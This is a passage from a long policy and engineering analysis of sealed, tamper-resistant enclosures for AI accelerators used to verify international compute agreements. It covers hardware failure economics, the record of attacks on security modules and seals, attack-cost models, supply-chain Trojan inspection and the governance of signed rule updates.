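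Spare accelerators are useful only if they can take over the work of failed ones. Petrie and Aarne think this is easier in an NVL72, where switches connect every accelerator to every other, than in Google's TPU clusters, where accelerators form a grid and pass data through their neighbours. According to *LUMION* (2025), operators of such grids must choose between keeping a large surplus of hardware and accepting network congestion that can halve the speed of a job.

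An owner of NVL72 racks could use 64 accelerators in each and hold eight in reserve. The reserve would last about 3.5 years at Meta's failure rate and 2.3 years at 5 per cent a year, but each accelerator in use would effectively cost 12.5 per cent more. That overhead is within the range estimated for large clusters. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects that they need 5 to 20 per cent more hardware than their work requires, to cope with GPU failures. *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* (Prabhudev and Ketkar) puts the buffer that companies can end up buying at 10 to 20 per cent. These figures are for machines that technicians can repair, so a permanently sealed fleet would probably need more.

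Better software reduces the training time lost to each failure. At about 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting the whole job takes 10 minutes. They divided the job into groups of thousands of GPUs that each train on different data, so the others can continue while one recovers. This increased the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 per cent. With software like this, a sealed rack that has lost too many accelerators can drop out of a job without stopping it, and another rack can take its place.

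Designers can also leave unreliable parts outside the enclosure. Storage drives caused 4.4 per cent of the interruptions at Meta, and network switches and cables caused another 5.3 per cent. A drive needs no physical protection if it holds only encrypted data. Cooling faults caused 2 of the 678 interruptions, which is encouraging for a closed cooling loop. However, a single leak could disable many accelerators.

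### Opening the box and sealing it again

The alternative to spares is to let someone open the enclosure, replace the failed parts and seal it again. The table compares four policies for a 72-accelerator rack over four years. It assumes that resealing takes the rack out of service for a week and that a failed tray spends 30 days at a repair facility.

| Policy | Computation lost at 3.3% a year | At 5% a year |
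|---|---|---|
| Never open the rack | 6.4% | 9.6% |
| Open the rack after every failure | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Open the rack once a year | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Send away each tray that has a failure | 1.1% | 1.6% |

Sending trays away costs least because only four accelerators are out of service at a time. An owner with a few sealed spare trays could avoid most of that loss. The figures exclude replacement parts, shipping and wages for resealing.

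They also leave out the security risk, since every repair gives the owner a legitimate reason to open the box. Petrie and Aarne want maintenance rules that stop anyone from passing off tampering as a repair. Harack and colleagues would have one of the Verifier's inspectors present whenever technicians work on the hardware, and they call for research into how much this would slow operations. The inspector has to come to the data centre if the enclosure holds a whole rack, but a single tray can be taken to an inspector at a facility both sides trust. A state that refuses to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres might accept the tray arrangement.

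Waiting for an outside repairer is already common. *SIGMA* (2025), a study of a cluster with about 2,000 accelerators, reports that a machine's repair time depended mainly on when an outside firm could service its accelerators.

Technicians also need to know which box to send for repair without looking inside. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that diagnoses faulty machines across Google's data centres. It reduced downtime by 18.3 per cent on GPU machines and 16.1 per cent on TPU machines. A sealed box could support this kind of diagnosis by releasing fault reports, but the guarantee processor would have to check that nobody was using them to smuggle out other data.

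Some faults are harder to trace. At Meta, 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors came from seven servers, and finding each cause took between several hours and several days. Meta's engineers ran test calculations and compared the results with those from a healthy machine. Engineers could do the same with a sealed machine, but they could not open it to examine the parts.

### What owners would pay

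The table gives dollar amounts for the added costs that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept. It uses Patel and Nishball's figure of $3.9 million for the full cost of a GB200 rack with its networking and storage, and a model by Epoch AI in which a one-gigawatt data centre full of these racks costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year to own and run.

| Political backing | Tolerable added cost | Per rack | Per year for a one-gigawatt data centre |
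|---|---|---|---|
| Typical circumstances | 1–2% | $39,000–78,000 | $85–170 million |
| Needed to satisfy regulation | 5% | $195,000 | $425 million |
| High-level support | 20% | $780,000 | $1.7 billion |

At Meta's failure rate, an owner who never opened the racks would need 6.9 per cent more of them. That exceeds the 5 per cent tolerance even before the cost of the enclosure, so permanently sealed racks would probably need high-level support. Sealed trays that are sent away for repair lose only 1.1 per cent. Under regulation, this would leave 3.9 per cent, or about $2,100 per accelerator, to pay for the walls, sensors, guarantee processor, extra cooling and repair facility. In typical circumstances, it would leave at most $490. Few owners would therefore be likely to adopt even sealed trays voluntarily unless they also wanted to protect their own models.

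## How well have tamper-resistant devices withstood attack?

Nobody has publicly broken the best commercial enclosures by physical means, but researchers have extracted keys from top-rated security modules through software flaws. They have also copied card details and PINs from certified payment terminals, and defeated all 244 kinds of tamper-indicating seal that one laboratory studied closely.

### From lid switches to sensing barriers

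Anderson traces hardware security modules to the cash machines of the 1970s in *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. Mikhail Atalla had the idea of a black box to manage bank customers' PINs, and banks adopted separate hardware because they doubted that ordinary operating systems could keep PINs from bank staff. The first modules were small computers in metal cases. Opening the lid cut the power to the memory that held the keys.

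Maintenance engineers were the hardest people to keep out because they had a legitimate reason to be alone with the machine. Manufacturers added light and tilt sensors, and later moved the batteries and other serviceable parts away from the core, which they set in hard epoxy. A competent attacker could still defeat these protections with a short time alone with the module, so manufacturers added a tamper-sensing mesh to the most expensive products.

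### The IBM 4758

IBM's 4758, a plug-in card worth about $4,000 according to the University of Cambridge, was the first device to reach Level 4, the top rating in the US standard FIPS 140. In November 2001, Clayton and Bond showed in *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* that they could extract its keys. They needed a $995 circuit board, about 20 minutes' access to the device and two days of computing.

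The attack that Petrie and Aarne mention as the break of an older IBM coprocessor exploited a software flaw, and the enclosure did not fail. The flaw was in the Common Cryptographic Architecture, banking software that was older than the card and that IBM supplied free with it. The researchers wrote in a page of reactions published by the University of Cambridge that they "remain impressed by the tamper-resistance of the hardware and firmware". IBM released a corrected version in February 2002.

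Anderson and his students tried hard to break the 4758 between 2000 and 2005, but never found a way to attack its hardware. This is the best public evidence in favour of enclosures. IBM had published a great deal about the design, the team was highly skilled, and a physical break would have made headlines. But they were a university group, without the budget or equipment of a national laboratory.

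IBM replied in 2001 that the attack required a trusted insider who could run programs of his choice on the bank's system, and that a well-run bank would prevent this. That defence does not work for a rule on AI computation, because the hardware's owner is the insider.

The later breaks of high-end modules that Anderson describes also exploited software. Bond, Cvrček and Murdoch found code in the Chrysalis-ITS Luna CA3 that let them export live keys. In 2019, Campana and Bédrune found a flaw in a Gemalto module that let them install their own firmware and copy all the module's secrets. They found it using an emulator from the maker's development kit, so they needed a real module only to confirm the result.

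FlexHEG's guarantee processor would be exposed to similar attacks because it accepts updates and reads data from other machines. A perfect enclosure would not help if an outside message could make the processor release its keys or fail to apply a rule.

### What a Level 4 certificate covers

Independent laboratories test modules against the requirements of FIPS 140. The current version, FIPS 140-3, has four levels of physical security, summarised here from a table by atsec (2019), a testing laboratory:

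| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | Tamper evidence and an opaque cover |
| 3 | Tamper detection and response on covers and doors, a strong enclosure or coating, and protection from direct probing |
| 4 | Tamper detection and response around the whole device, plus protection against abnormal conditions and induced faults |

Abnormal conditions include temperatures and voltages outside the normal range. AMD's *Physical Security* explains that at Level 3, a manufacturer can either build in protection against these conditions or show by testing that they do not compromise the module. Level 4 requires built-in protection. In the previous version of the standard, as reproduced by the storage company DataLocker, the aim of Level 4 was "detecting and responding to all unauthorized attempts at physical access".

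The gap between FIPS Level 3 and Level 4 is very large because the standard adopted only the lowest three and the highest of the six levels that IBM's engineers had originally proposed. Anderson writes that experts could often break Level 3 devices easily, sometimes with a Swiss army knife. Without knowing the level, a buyer can therefore infer little about a module's physical strength from its FIPS certificate.

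Even a Level 4 certificate omits much of what the parties to an AI agreement would need to know. It does not give the cost of breaking the first device or the thousandth. It may also cover only part of the system. The 4758's certificate applied to the hardware and firmware, so it remained valid after Clayton and Bond took the keys. Anderson describes the reverse problem in a smartcard whose high rating under the Common Criteria, another certification scheme, applied to the operating system. The chip underneath had no real defence against physical probing.

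The required response to tampering is also narrower than FlexHEG's. AMD describes it as immediate zeroisation of the module's unprotected secrets, so a module could earn the certificate even if its processors still worked after tampering.

Manufacturers also choose the laboratory that tests their product, and Anderson argues that they have good reason to pick the most lenient one. For a treaty, the other parties would need a say in that choice.

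### A certified server

The ENFORCER, made by Private Machines in New York, is the closest of the certified products to a sealed AI machine. NIST, the US standards agency, validated the R1 model in May 2021, and its *Certificate #3932* (2021) describes the R1 as a Level 4 enclosure that immediately erases its secrets if someone tampers with it. *Private Machines*, a listing by the software company HashiCorp, describes a related model, the SRX1, as the first "cloud-ready server" with a Level 4 certificate. According to the listing, intruders cannot reach its data even with physical access, but this is a marketing claim that goes further than the certificate.

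The ENFORCER shows that Level 4 protection is possible for a server as well as for a small plug-in card. But neither description mentions large accelerators, so the product does not show whether the same protection would work around a rack that gives off 227 kilowatts of heat.

The R1 is certified under FIPS 140-2. NIST planned to move all remaining FIPS 140-2 validations to a historical list on 21 September 2026, an administrative change that does not suggest a weakness. A successor, the R2, was awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

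### Payment terminals

Payment terminals are cheaper than security modules, and shopkeepers, staff and customers can all handle them. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) tested two of the models most widely used in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for less than $20 each.

Both terminals had passed an evaluation by Visa. To pass, a terminal had to meet at least one of four conditions:

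- Defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal.
- Inserting a device to steal PINs would cost more than $25,000.
- Inserting such a device would take more than ten hours.
- The terminal would detect the insertion.

The researchers found that neither terminal met any of the four. After some practice, they needed a few cheap items and a few minutes' work on each terminal to record card details and PINs. They then repeated the attack on a terminal in a London shop for a BBC programme, using a journalist's card, without setting off the tamper response.

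Most of the individual protections worked as intended, and both terminals protected the banks' cryptographic keys fairly well. But the designers left customers' data exposed elsewhere in the same case. An AI enclosure could fail in the same way if it protected the attestation key but left open another route for data to reach the accelerator.

Drimer and colleagues blame incentives as well as engineering for the terminals' weaknesses. Merchants bought terminals from a list the banks had approved, while customers often bore the losses from fraud. An AI agreement would have a similar problem, since the hardware's owner would pay for an enclosure meant mainly to protect everyone else.

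The 2025 attacks on confidential-computing chips belong in a separate category, because the makers of those chips had not promised to resist physical attack.

### Tamper-indicating seals

Seals have the worst record. They matter here because the tamper-evident enclosure that Petrie and Aarne want to build first could use existing seals. An attacker defeats a seal by opening it and then resealing or replacing it without being detected.

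Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, reports on 244 kinds of seal that his team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied in detail. They ranged from simple mechanical seals to advanced electronic ones. One practised person could defeat every kind with tools and supplies that almost anyone could get. These are the results for the fastest attack on each:

| | Mean | Median |
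|---|---|---|
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of each further attack | $0.62 | $0.09 |

*Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) reports that more expensive seals took only slightly longer to defeat. Each extra dollar in price added about 0.3 seconds, and price accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in defeat time (the correlation was 0.10). More than half of the seals were in use for critical purposes, and 19 per cent had a role in nuclear safeguards.

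Petrie and Aarne accept that some Cold War seals could be defeated, but they think it would be difficult to tamper with a large share of a data centre's accelerators undetected. If the seals were like the average one in this study, one person could defeat 1,000 of them in about 23 hours, at 1.4 minutes each, for roughly $700. Any serious difficulty would have to come from other layers of protection, such as cameras.

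The evidence for these successes varies in quality. The team developed 393 attacks on the 244 seals, but tested only 14 per cent of the attacks on the people who used or inspected the seals. It used rigorous blind trials for half of those. For another 52 per cent, a demonstration or briefing convinced the users that the attack would work. For the remaining 34 per cent, the team relied on its own judgement.

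A separate test suggests that the team did not judge its own results too favorably. At a 2006 conference, 71 tamper-detection specialists examined packaging, some of which a college student had tampered with using simple methods. The specialists did statistically no better than guessing.

Sixty per cent of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, most of which involved better procedures for installing and inspecting the seals. These help protect an enclosure that trained inspectors will visit, but not one that has to work without inspection.

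Johnston also proposes a better kind of seal, which he calls "anti-evidence". An ordinary seal has to preserve a sign of tampering until an inspector arrives, and an intruder can hide the sign or fit a fresh counterfeit. An anti-evidence seal starts with secret information showing that nobody has opened it, and erases this information when someone does. The intruder then has no sign of tampering to hide, and cannot counterfeit the erased secret. A tamper-responsive enclosure works on the same principle when it erases its keys. Johnston and Warner list several unsolved problems with their prototypes, including battery life, false alarms and intruders who get past the sensors.

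### How much "not publicly broken" is worth

Petrie and Aarne counted four devices for sale in April 2025 with the highest FIPS 140 rating, all from IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. This is stronger evidence of security if many capable people have tried.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a design has a serious flaw, and that a good team would find such a flaw 30 per cent of the time. If one team tries and fails, the chance of a flaw falls only to 41 per cent. If five independent teams fail, it falls to 14 per cent. If nobody has tried, it stays at 50 per cent. An intelligence agency that broke the design would probably keep quiet, so the absence of public breaks shows only that any public attempts have failed.

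Outsiders had good documentation for the 4758, and at least one skilled team spent years working on it. Petrie and Aarne found little public information about the tamper-resistant features of the newer devices. Secrecy can slow an attacker, but it also discourages the independent testing that would give others a reason to trust the device. It has not been a strong defence for smartcards. Anderson writes that almost none of the actual attacks on them used inside information, and that most began with a card bought at retail.

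Expert endorsement has also proved unreliable. In *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note*, Anderson and Kuhn found a vulnerability in a device that a government signals agency had called "the most secure processor generally available".

Protection that is adequate when a device goes on sale may not remain so. In 2001, Anderson advised the chipmaker Actel on a design that included countermeasures against all the attacks the team knew about. Around 2009, his colleague Sergei Skorobogatov came close to reading its keys with a detector sold to hobby astronomers, and succeeded after refining the technique. Anderson's own verdicts on smartcards have changed too:

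| Edition of his textbook | Verdict on breaking a smartcard |
|---|---|
| 2001 | No known technology would stop a skilled and determined attacker |
| 2007 | Could take a year and more than $1 million, with no certainty of success |
| 2020 | Cost likely to fall through the tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps to a few thousand |

Defences improved between the first two editions because pay-television companies and banks invested in them. Attackers then began to catch up as laboratory equipment improved and more people learned to use it. Companies can replace smartcards quickly and cheaply after attackers break them, but replacing the enclosures on 100,000 accelerators would take much longer.

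Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. That seems reasonable given how smartcards and other chips have fared against attack, although no public break of a Level 4 enclosure confirms it. Petrie and Aarne also mention rumours that the US government has more advanced protection. The unknown cost of breaking each device is a bigger gap in the evidence, because their standard is that a break should cost the attacker more than it gains them.

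### When an attack pays

A simple model shows what that standard requires. Let *F* be the one-time cost of developing an attack, *c* the cost of applying it to each device, and *V* the value to the attacker of each accelerator it frees. The attack pays if

*n*(*V* − *c*) > *F*

where *n* is the number of devices. Take *F* = $50 million, *c* = $5,000 and *V* = $30,000, all purely illustrative. Each freed accelerator then brings a net gain of $25,000, so the attacker breaks even at 2,000 devices. An owner of 100,000 would come out $2.45 billion ahead, and the development cost would amount to only $500 per device.

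This is why a repeatable attack is the main danger. A $50 million development cost sounds prohibitive, and it would be for someone with 500 accelerators. For a state with a large fleet it is a minor expense. The next table changes one figure at a time:

| Change | Devices needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 2,000 |
| *F* doubles to $100 million | 4,000 |
| *F* falls to $5 million | 200 |
| *c* falls to $500 | About 1,700 |
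| *c* rises to $25,000 | 10,000 |
| *c* rises to $30,000 or more | The attack never pays |
| *V* rises to $100,000 | About 530 |

Raising *c* above *V* makes an attack unprofitable for a fleet of any size, whereas raising *F* only increases the size of the fleet that makes an attack worthwhile. A high *F* is also a less durable defence, because if a researcher publishes a method or one state sells it to another, the next attacker starts with most of the development done.

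Anderson explains that pay-television cards often shared a secret key, so one successful break let pirates sell hundreds of thousands of copies, at great expense to the companies. Breaking a bank card, by contrast, lets a thief loot only one account. Enclosures in a fleet should therefore not share secrets, which is another reason to be wary of locking every accelerator with the same firmware.

Requiring physical repairs is a better way to raise *c*. Anderson estimates that renting a focused ion beam machine costs about $100 an hour, so an attack needing 300 hours per chip would cost $30,000 in machine time alone. At one minute per repair, restoring a chip would cost about $1,700 if it had 1,000 of the antifuses described earlier, and about $1.7 million if it had a million. A state that owned its machines would pay less per hour, but it would still need enough machines and skilled operators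 for the whole fleet.

A destructive tamper response raises the cost of an attack further, because failed attempts destroy accelerators that the owner could have kept using within the rules. Suppose each accelerator is worth $30,000 to the owner under the rules, and freeing it from them adds another $30,000. If the attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the average gain per attempt is $19,000 (0.9 × $30,000 − $5,000 − 0.1 × $30,000), and the attacker needs about 2,600 attempts to break even. If it succeeds half the time, the attacker loses an average of $5,000 per attempt. The attack can pay only if it succeeds more than 58 per cent of the time.

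The hardest figure to estimate is *V*, the extra benefit of breaking the rule, which may have little to do with the accelerator's price. A company that can do nearly all its work within the rule gains little by breaking it. A government that expects a decisive military advantage might gain far more than $100,000 from each chip, and even the highest realistic *c* may not deter it.

A thief who needs to open only one enclosure to steal a model's weights profits if the weights are worth more than *F* + *c*, which is $50,005,000 with the original figures. Nearly all of this protection comes from *F*, which a published attack method can eliminate.

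### Where AI tools could change the costs

The costs that Johnston, Drimer and Anderson report date from 2020 or earlier, before AI systems could do much of an attacker's technical work. Anderson wrote that anyone could rent equipment to reverse engineer a chip and buy the software to reconstruct its circuits, so skilled people were the scarce resource. Commercial laboratories in China charged about 30 cents per logic gate, or $30,000 for a typical smartcard with 100,000 gates.

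AI tools that could take over part of this analysis would mainly reduce *F*. A tenfold reduction in the example would lower the break-even point from 2,000 devices to 200, so many more owners would have enough devices to make the attack worthwhile. The effect on *c* would be smaller for a physical attack, since someone would still have to open each enclosure and work on the chips inside.

This change affects attacks on firmware more. Once an attacker has found a flaw, exploiting it on another device can cost almost nothing, so *F* is nearly the whole cost. Manufacturers can use the same tools to search for flaws before they seal the enclosures. They can also correct firmware later if the owner accepts updates, but correcting a weak wall or a badly placed sensor requires opening the enclosure.

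## Why would rivals trust what is inside a sealed box?

Neither the Verifier nor the Prover can open the enclosure to check its contents, because that would trigger the tamper response. The Verifier has to worry about a hidden bypass, such as a second copy of the signing key or a secret command that makes the guarantee processor stop counting. The Prover has to worry that the box will report on its work or shut it down.

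The main danger depends on who built the box. It is a bypass if the Prover's own industry did, and spying or a kill switch if the Verifier's industry did. Choosing a factory in a trusted country doesn't remove these dangers. An expert interviewed in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* points out that a factory on home soil can still employ spies, or people whom a foreign state can pressure.

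### What an inspection can find

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. According to NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), the risk of a Trojan is greatest during design and manufacture, before the buyer has seen the chip.

Running a finished chip and checking its outputs does no damage, but a Trojan can stay inactive until it receives a particular input. If the trigger is a 128-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to test them all.

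The alternative is to strip the chip layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. This is slow and destroys the chip. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon. At 5 nanometres per pixel and 10 million pixels a second, one microscope would need about 38 days for each layer, and the chip has more than a dozen layers.

Even a complete set of images can miss a Trojan. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verifying AI treaties, describes one that researchers made by changing only the dopants, the impurities that control how a transistor conducts. This adds no circuits and does not alter the layout, so an electron microscope reveals almost no sign of it. The draft also says that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded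 only with extremely simple chips. It quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

### When sampling is enough

Since a thorough inspection destroys the chip, inspectors can examine only a sample, and nobody has opened the chips that go into service. A clean sample is still evidence against cheating if a cheat would need to alter many units. If inspectors destroy a random fraction *p* of all units and *n* units are altered, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered unit is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

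Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one altered device if a cheat slipped in 1,000, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if the cheat needed just one. The table shows how much of a fleet of 100,000 inspectors would have to destroy in testing to raise the chance to 95 per cent.

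| Altered units in the fleet | Share to destroy | Units destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 100 | 3% | 2,950 |
| 10 | 26% | 25,900 |
| 1 | 95% | 95,000 |

At $30,000 each, 300 accelerators would cost $9 million, which the parties to a large agreement could afford. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a Prover who wants to hide a large training run. It also gives the Prover some protection against a kill switch, since disabling a handful of machines would achieve little, but almost none against a spy who needs only one doctored box to steal a model's weights.

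These figures hold only if inspectors always recognise an altered unit. If they recognise only one in ten altered units, the 63 per cent falls to about 10 per cent. The figures also cover only units that differ from the agreed design. A backdoor in the design itself would be in every unit, so inspectors comparing a chip with its blueprints would find that they match.

The selection must also be honest. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of notes from a cryptography workshop, explores ways to test hardware without relying on the manufacturer's honesty. Rival states could choose the serial numbers with a coin-flip protocol, which prevents either side from steering the result. Each side commits to a secret random number before either reveals one, and the two numbers together determine the choice.

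Someone still has to make sure that the chip arriving at the laboratory is the one selected. The laboratory could also falsely claim to have found a Trojan to discredit a rival or get out of an agreement. Because the test destroys the chip, a second laboratory could not repeat it, so experts from both sides would have to take the chip apart together.

### Open designs and simpler chips

The shared design has to be checked separately, because sampling does not cover it. Aarne and Petrie favour open-source components that anyone can study, and name the security-chip projects OpenTitan and Caliptra as promising starting points. Commercial security modules are a weaker basis because their makers rush to market and plan for less capable attackers.

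Publishing a design may not be enough to satisfy a suspicious state. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, even though both were published. They therefore propose that the designers justify every choice to the other side's experts, or that rival states design the components together from the start. They think the enclosure needs these measures most. Mathematicians can prove that software or logic meets its specification, but there is no comparable proof that a wall will stop every tool.

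A published design also shows only what the factory was supposed to make. Simpler chips make it easier to check what the factory actually made. At the microscope speed assumed above, imaging a 4-square-millimetre chip takes about four and a half hours per layer instead of 38 days. If its features were ten times larger, coarser images would be enough, and each layer would take less than three minutes.

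A chip this simple could hold the signing key or run the tamper sensors, but it could not do the guarantee processor's whole job. In the FlexHEG design, that processor has to encrypt hundreds of gigabytes a second and preferably redo a sample of the accelerator's calculations. If the work were split, the simple chip, which inspectors can image, would sign whatever it receives from a faster chip that is harder to image. A simple chip helps most when the rule is modest, such as counting hours of use.

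Under the working draft, the only parts both sides would have to trust are ones with no logic. One example is a passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light so that both sides receive the same data. Either side could remove one without notice and take it to a laboratory.

### Parts from both sides

Rival blocs that cannot agree on a single chip could each supply one. Aarne and Petrie describe a device in which all data passes through two processors built to the same specification, one from each bloc. If their outputs differ, the device locks. A cheater would need a backdoor in both processors to get a forbidden computation past them. Countries outside the two blocs could also rely on the device if they believed the blocs were not colluding.

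Using two processors makes a secret bypass harder but a kill switch easier, which is a drawback for the Prover. Because the device locks on any mismatch, either bloc could stop it by making its own processor give wrong answers. An accidental fault in either processor would also stop it.

The part that compares the two outputs needs an enclosure that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting enclosures from different blocs. An intruder would have to defeat both, but a false alarm in either could destroy the accelerator. They estimate that duplication might raise the overhead from 5 per cent of the hardware's cost to 10 per cent. That is twice what they guess developers would accept to satisfy a regulation, so the arrangement would need strong political support.

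A cheaper option is for each bloc to make the enclosures for the other's accelerators. Each bloc then wants the enclosures it makes to be strong, because its rival might try to break into them. A bloc might know a secret way into the enclosures it designed, but it would have no access to the machines. Aarne and Petrie would not have the blocs make each other's guarantee processors, since a hidden flaw in the licensing system could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

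*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that avoids the shared processor. A device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world computes hashes (short fingerprints) of all the traffic. The Verifier receives only the hashes, and an optical splitter lets the Prover see everything the Verifier gets. Later, the Verifier can demand the data behind a random selection of hashes. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 demands have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

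This removes the need to prove that any single chip is clean, but it assumes that someone physically monitors the building to make sure no data leaves by another route. It is an alternative to a stand-alone enclosure and could not make one trustworthy.

### Watching the chips being made

A Trojan is easier to find while the chip is being built, because each layer is exposed before the next one covers it. Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues (2021), in *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing*, patented a method that builds a three-dimensional image from the factory's measurements during production and compares it with an image built from the design. It aims to detect added circuits or a swapped mask (the stencil for a layer) without destroying the chip. A dopant change that doesn't alter the shapes might still go undetected, and the measurements depend on the reliability of the factory's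 instruments.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), published in April by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the broadest study of these methods. It traces attacks from design through manufacture, compares them with existing countermeasures, and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Cankaya and colleagues list some of the attacks it covers: a malicious circuit block licensed from another company, a dopant change, and a piece of silicon swapped for another inside the package. Nobody can patch these once the chip is in use.

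Ilhan and colleagues propose several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. In a sealed AI machine, those would presumably be the guarantee processor and the tamper circuit. Neutral third parties would carry out the checks. Because chipmakers guard their processes closely, the researchers also recommend ways to share production data without exposing trade secrets. They want rival states to be able to measure trust in hardware. For a stand-alone enclosure, this would mean letting outsiders, or at least their instruments, into the factory.

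Aarne and Petrie describe what such oversight might involve for the guarantee processor:

- The manufacturing equipment would make only the agreed design unless a representative of an international body authorised a change.
- Staff from each major bloc would be on site at all times, alongside cameras.
- Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and chance would decide which laboratory received it.
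- Inspectors would test about one finished device in a thousand in depth, trigger its tamper response, and photograph the inside of some of these chips.
- Each customer would receive a random selection of devices.

Random delivery makes it harder for a state to obtain secretly altered devices without being caught. Suppose a state buys a tenth of all devices and wants 1,000 with a secret bypass. If it could choose its own batch, it would have to corrupt only 1,000 units. With random delivery, nine out of ten corrupted units would go to other buyers, so it would have to corrupt 10,000. The chance that inspectors select at least one corrupted unit would rise from 63 per cent to more than 99.99 per cent. Random delivery is less effective against a manufacturer that wants to spy on everyone else, because most of its corrupted units would still reach their targets.

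Devices also have to travel between factories, and Aarne and Petrie propose shipping them in highly secure tamper-evident packaging. One practised person easily defeated every seal that Johnston's team studied, so the packaging would need guards or cameras along the way.

Aarne and Petrie think that getting past all these layers would be extremely difficult, and that even an imperfect version would probably leave production harder to attack than the finished devices. The protection depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. If four independent layers each miss a doctored chip 20 per cent of the time, all four miss it 0.16 per cent of the time. But if one government has agents in three of them, it has a 20 per cent chance of getting a doctored chip through.

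One proposal for finding flaws in the shared design is to offer bounties. Outside researchers would receive randomly chosen devices to attack, and official teams, including intelligence agencies, would earn rewards for managing to corrupt the production process. The proposal also calls for publishing the oversight procedures, since the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would already know them. Bounties can attract the kind of independent testing that gave IBM's 4758 its reputation, but they are less likely to persuade an intelligence agency to report a flaw that its government could use against a whole fleet of devices.

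### Who signs a change to the rules

Once the box is sealed, whoever can update its software can undo this work. The FlexHEG design accepts an update only if enough authorised parties have signed it. Aarne and Petrie examine how states might divide the power to approve updates.

In their basic arrangement, a small group of approvers, such as three major states or blocs, must all sign each new rule. Because any of them can veto a rule, none has to fear that the others will turn its own chips against it. However, rules can be only as strict as the least worried approver will accept. Smaller states could act together as one additional approver.

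The alternative is to approve updates by a vote in which *k* of *n* votes are enough, so a state can block an update alone only if it holds more than *n* − *k* votes. If a state holds fewer, the others could pass a rule that slows down a type of chip only that state relies on. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto.

If the software expires, a single approver could coerce every AI company in the world by threatening not to sign the next version. Each version would last for a limited time, perhaps one month at first and longer once the software has proved reliable. Without a new version, the device would lock or fall back to stricter rules that allow only small-scale computation. The worst case is an approver that has secretly broken the enclosures on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

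Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of approvers extend the life of the current version. This creates a different danger. An approver could publicly agree to a stricter rule, then secretly sign an extension of the old version for some of its own data centres, where the sealed machines would have no way of knowing that a newer rule existed. With three approvers, the choice looks like this:

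| Signatures needed for an extension | Who can stop all the chips by refusing | Who can secretly keep the old rules alive |
|---|---|---|
| One | Only all three together | Any one |
| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Any one | Only all three together |

No option in the table removes both dangers. Requiring two signatures is probably the best compromise, although two approvers could still work together to make demands of the third.

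Devices could also attest to which version they are running, but this needs outside contact, and an owner could report missing devices as lost in transit. A more self-contained remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a sealed guarantee processor that will not sign two conflicting versions. The approvers would then depend on the same kind of box that they are trying to govern. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this remedy to future research.

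### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The reception of Nvidia's H20, a less advanced accelerator sold in China, gives some idea of how a state might react to a rival's sealed box. The H20 had no such enclosure, but in May 2025 members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to verify their location to prevent smuggling into China.

On 31 July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia and asked for an explanation and proof, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for "tracking and positioning" functions, and American experts who had reportedly disclosed that this technology and "remote shutdown" were already mature in Nvidia's chips. The report did not describe an actual backdoor.

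Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and never should. It compared such features to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 NSA project that offered strong encryption but kept a way in for the government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the Clipper Chip, and users trusted it less because the government had access. Nvidia's reply included no technical evidence that outsiders could use to check the H20, and no company could have proved that a chip that complex was free of backdoors.

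Despite the denial, Chinese authorities had sent notices by 12 August discouraging firms from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The Chinese columnist Wang Xinxi, quoted in Asia Times, argued that a backdoor was technically possible because all Nvidia's computing chips have private areas with encrypted data. A stand-alone enclosure would invite the same suspicion, since almost everything in it would be private.

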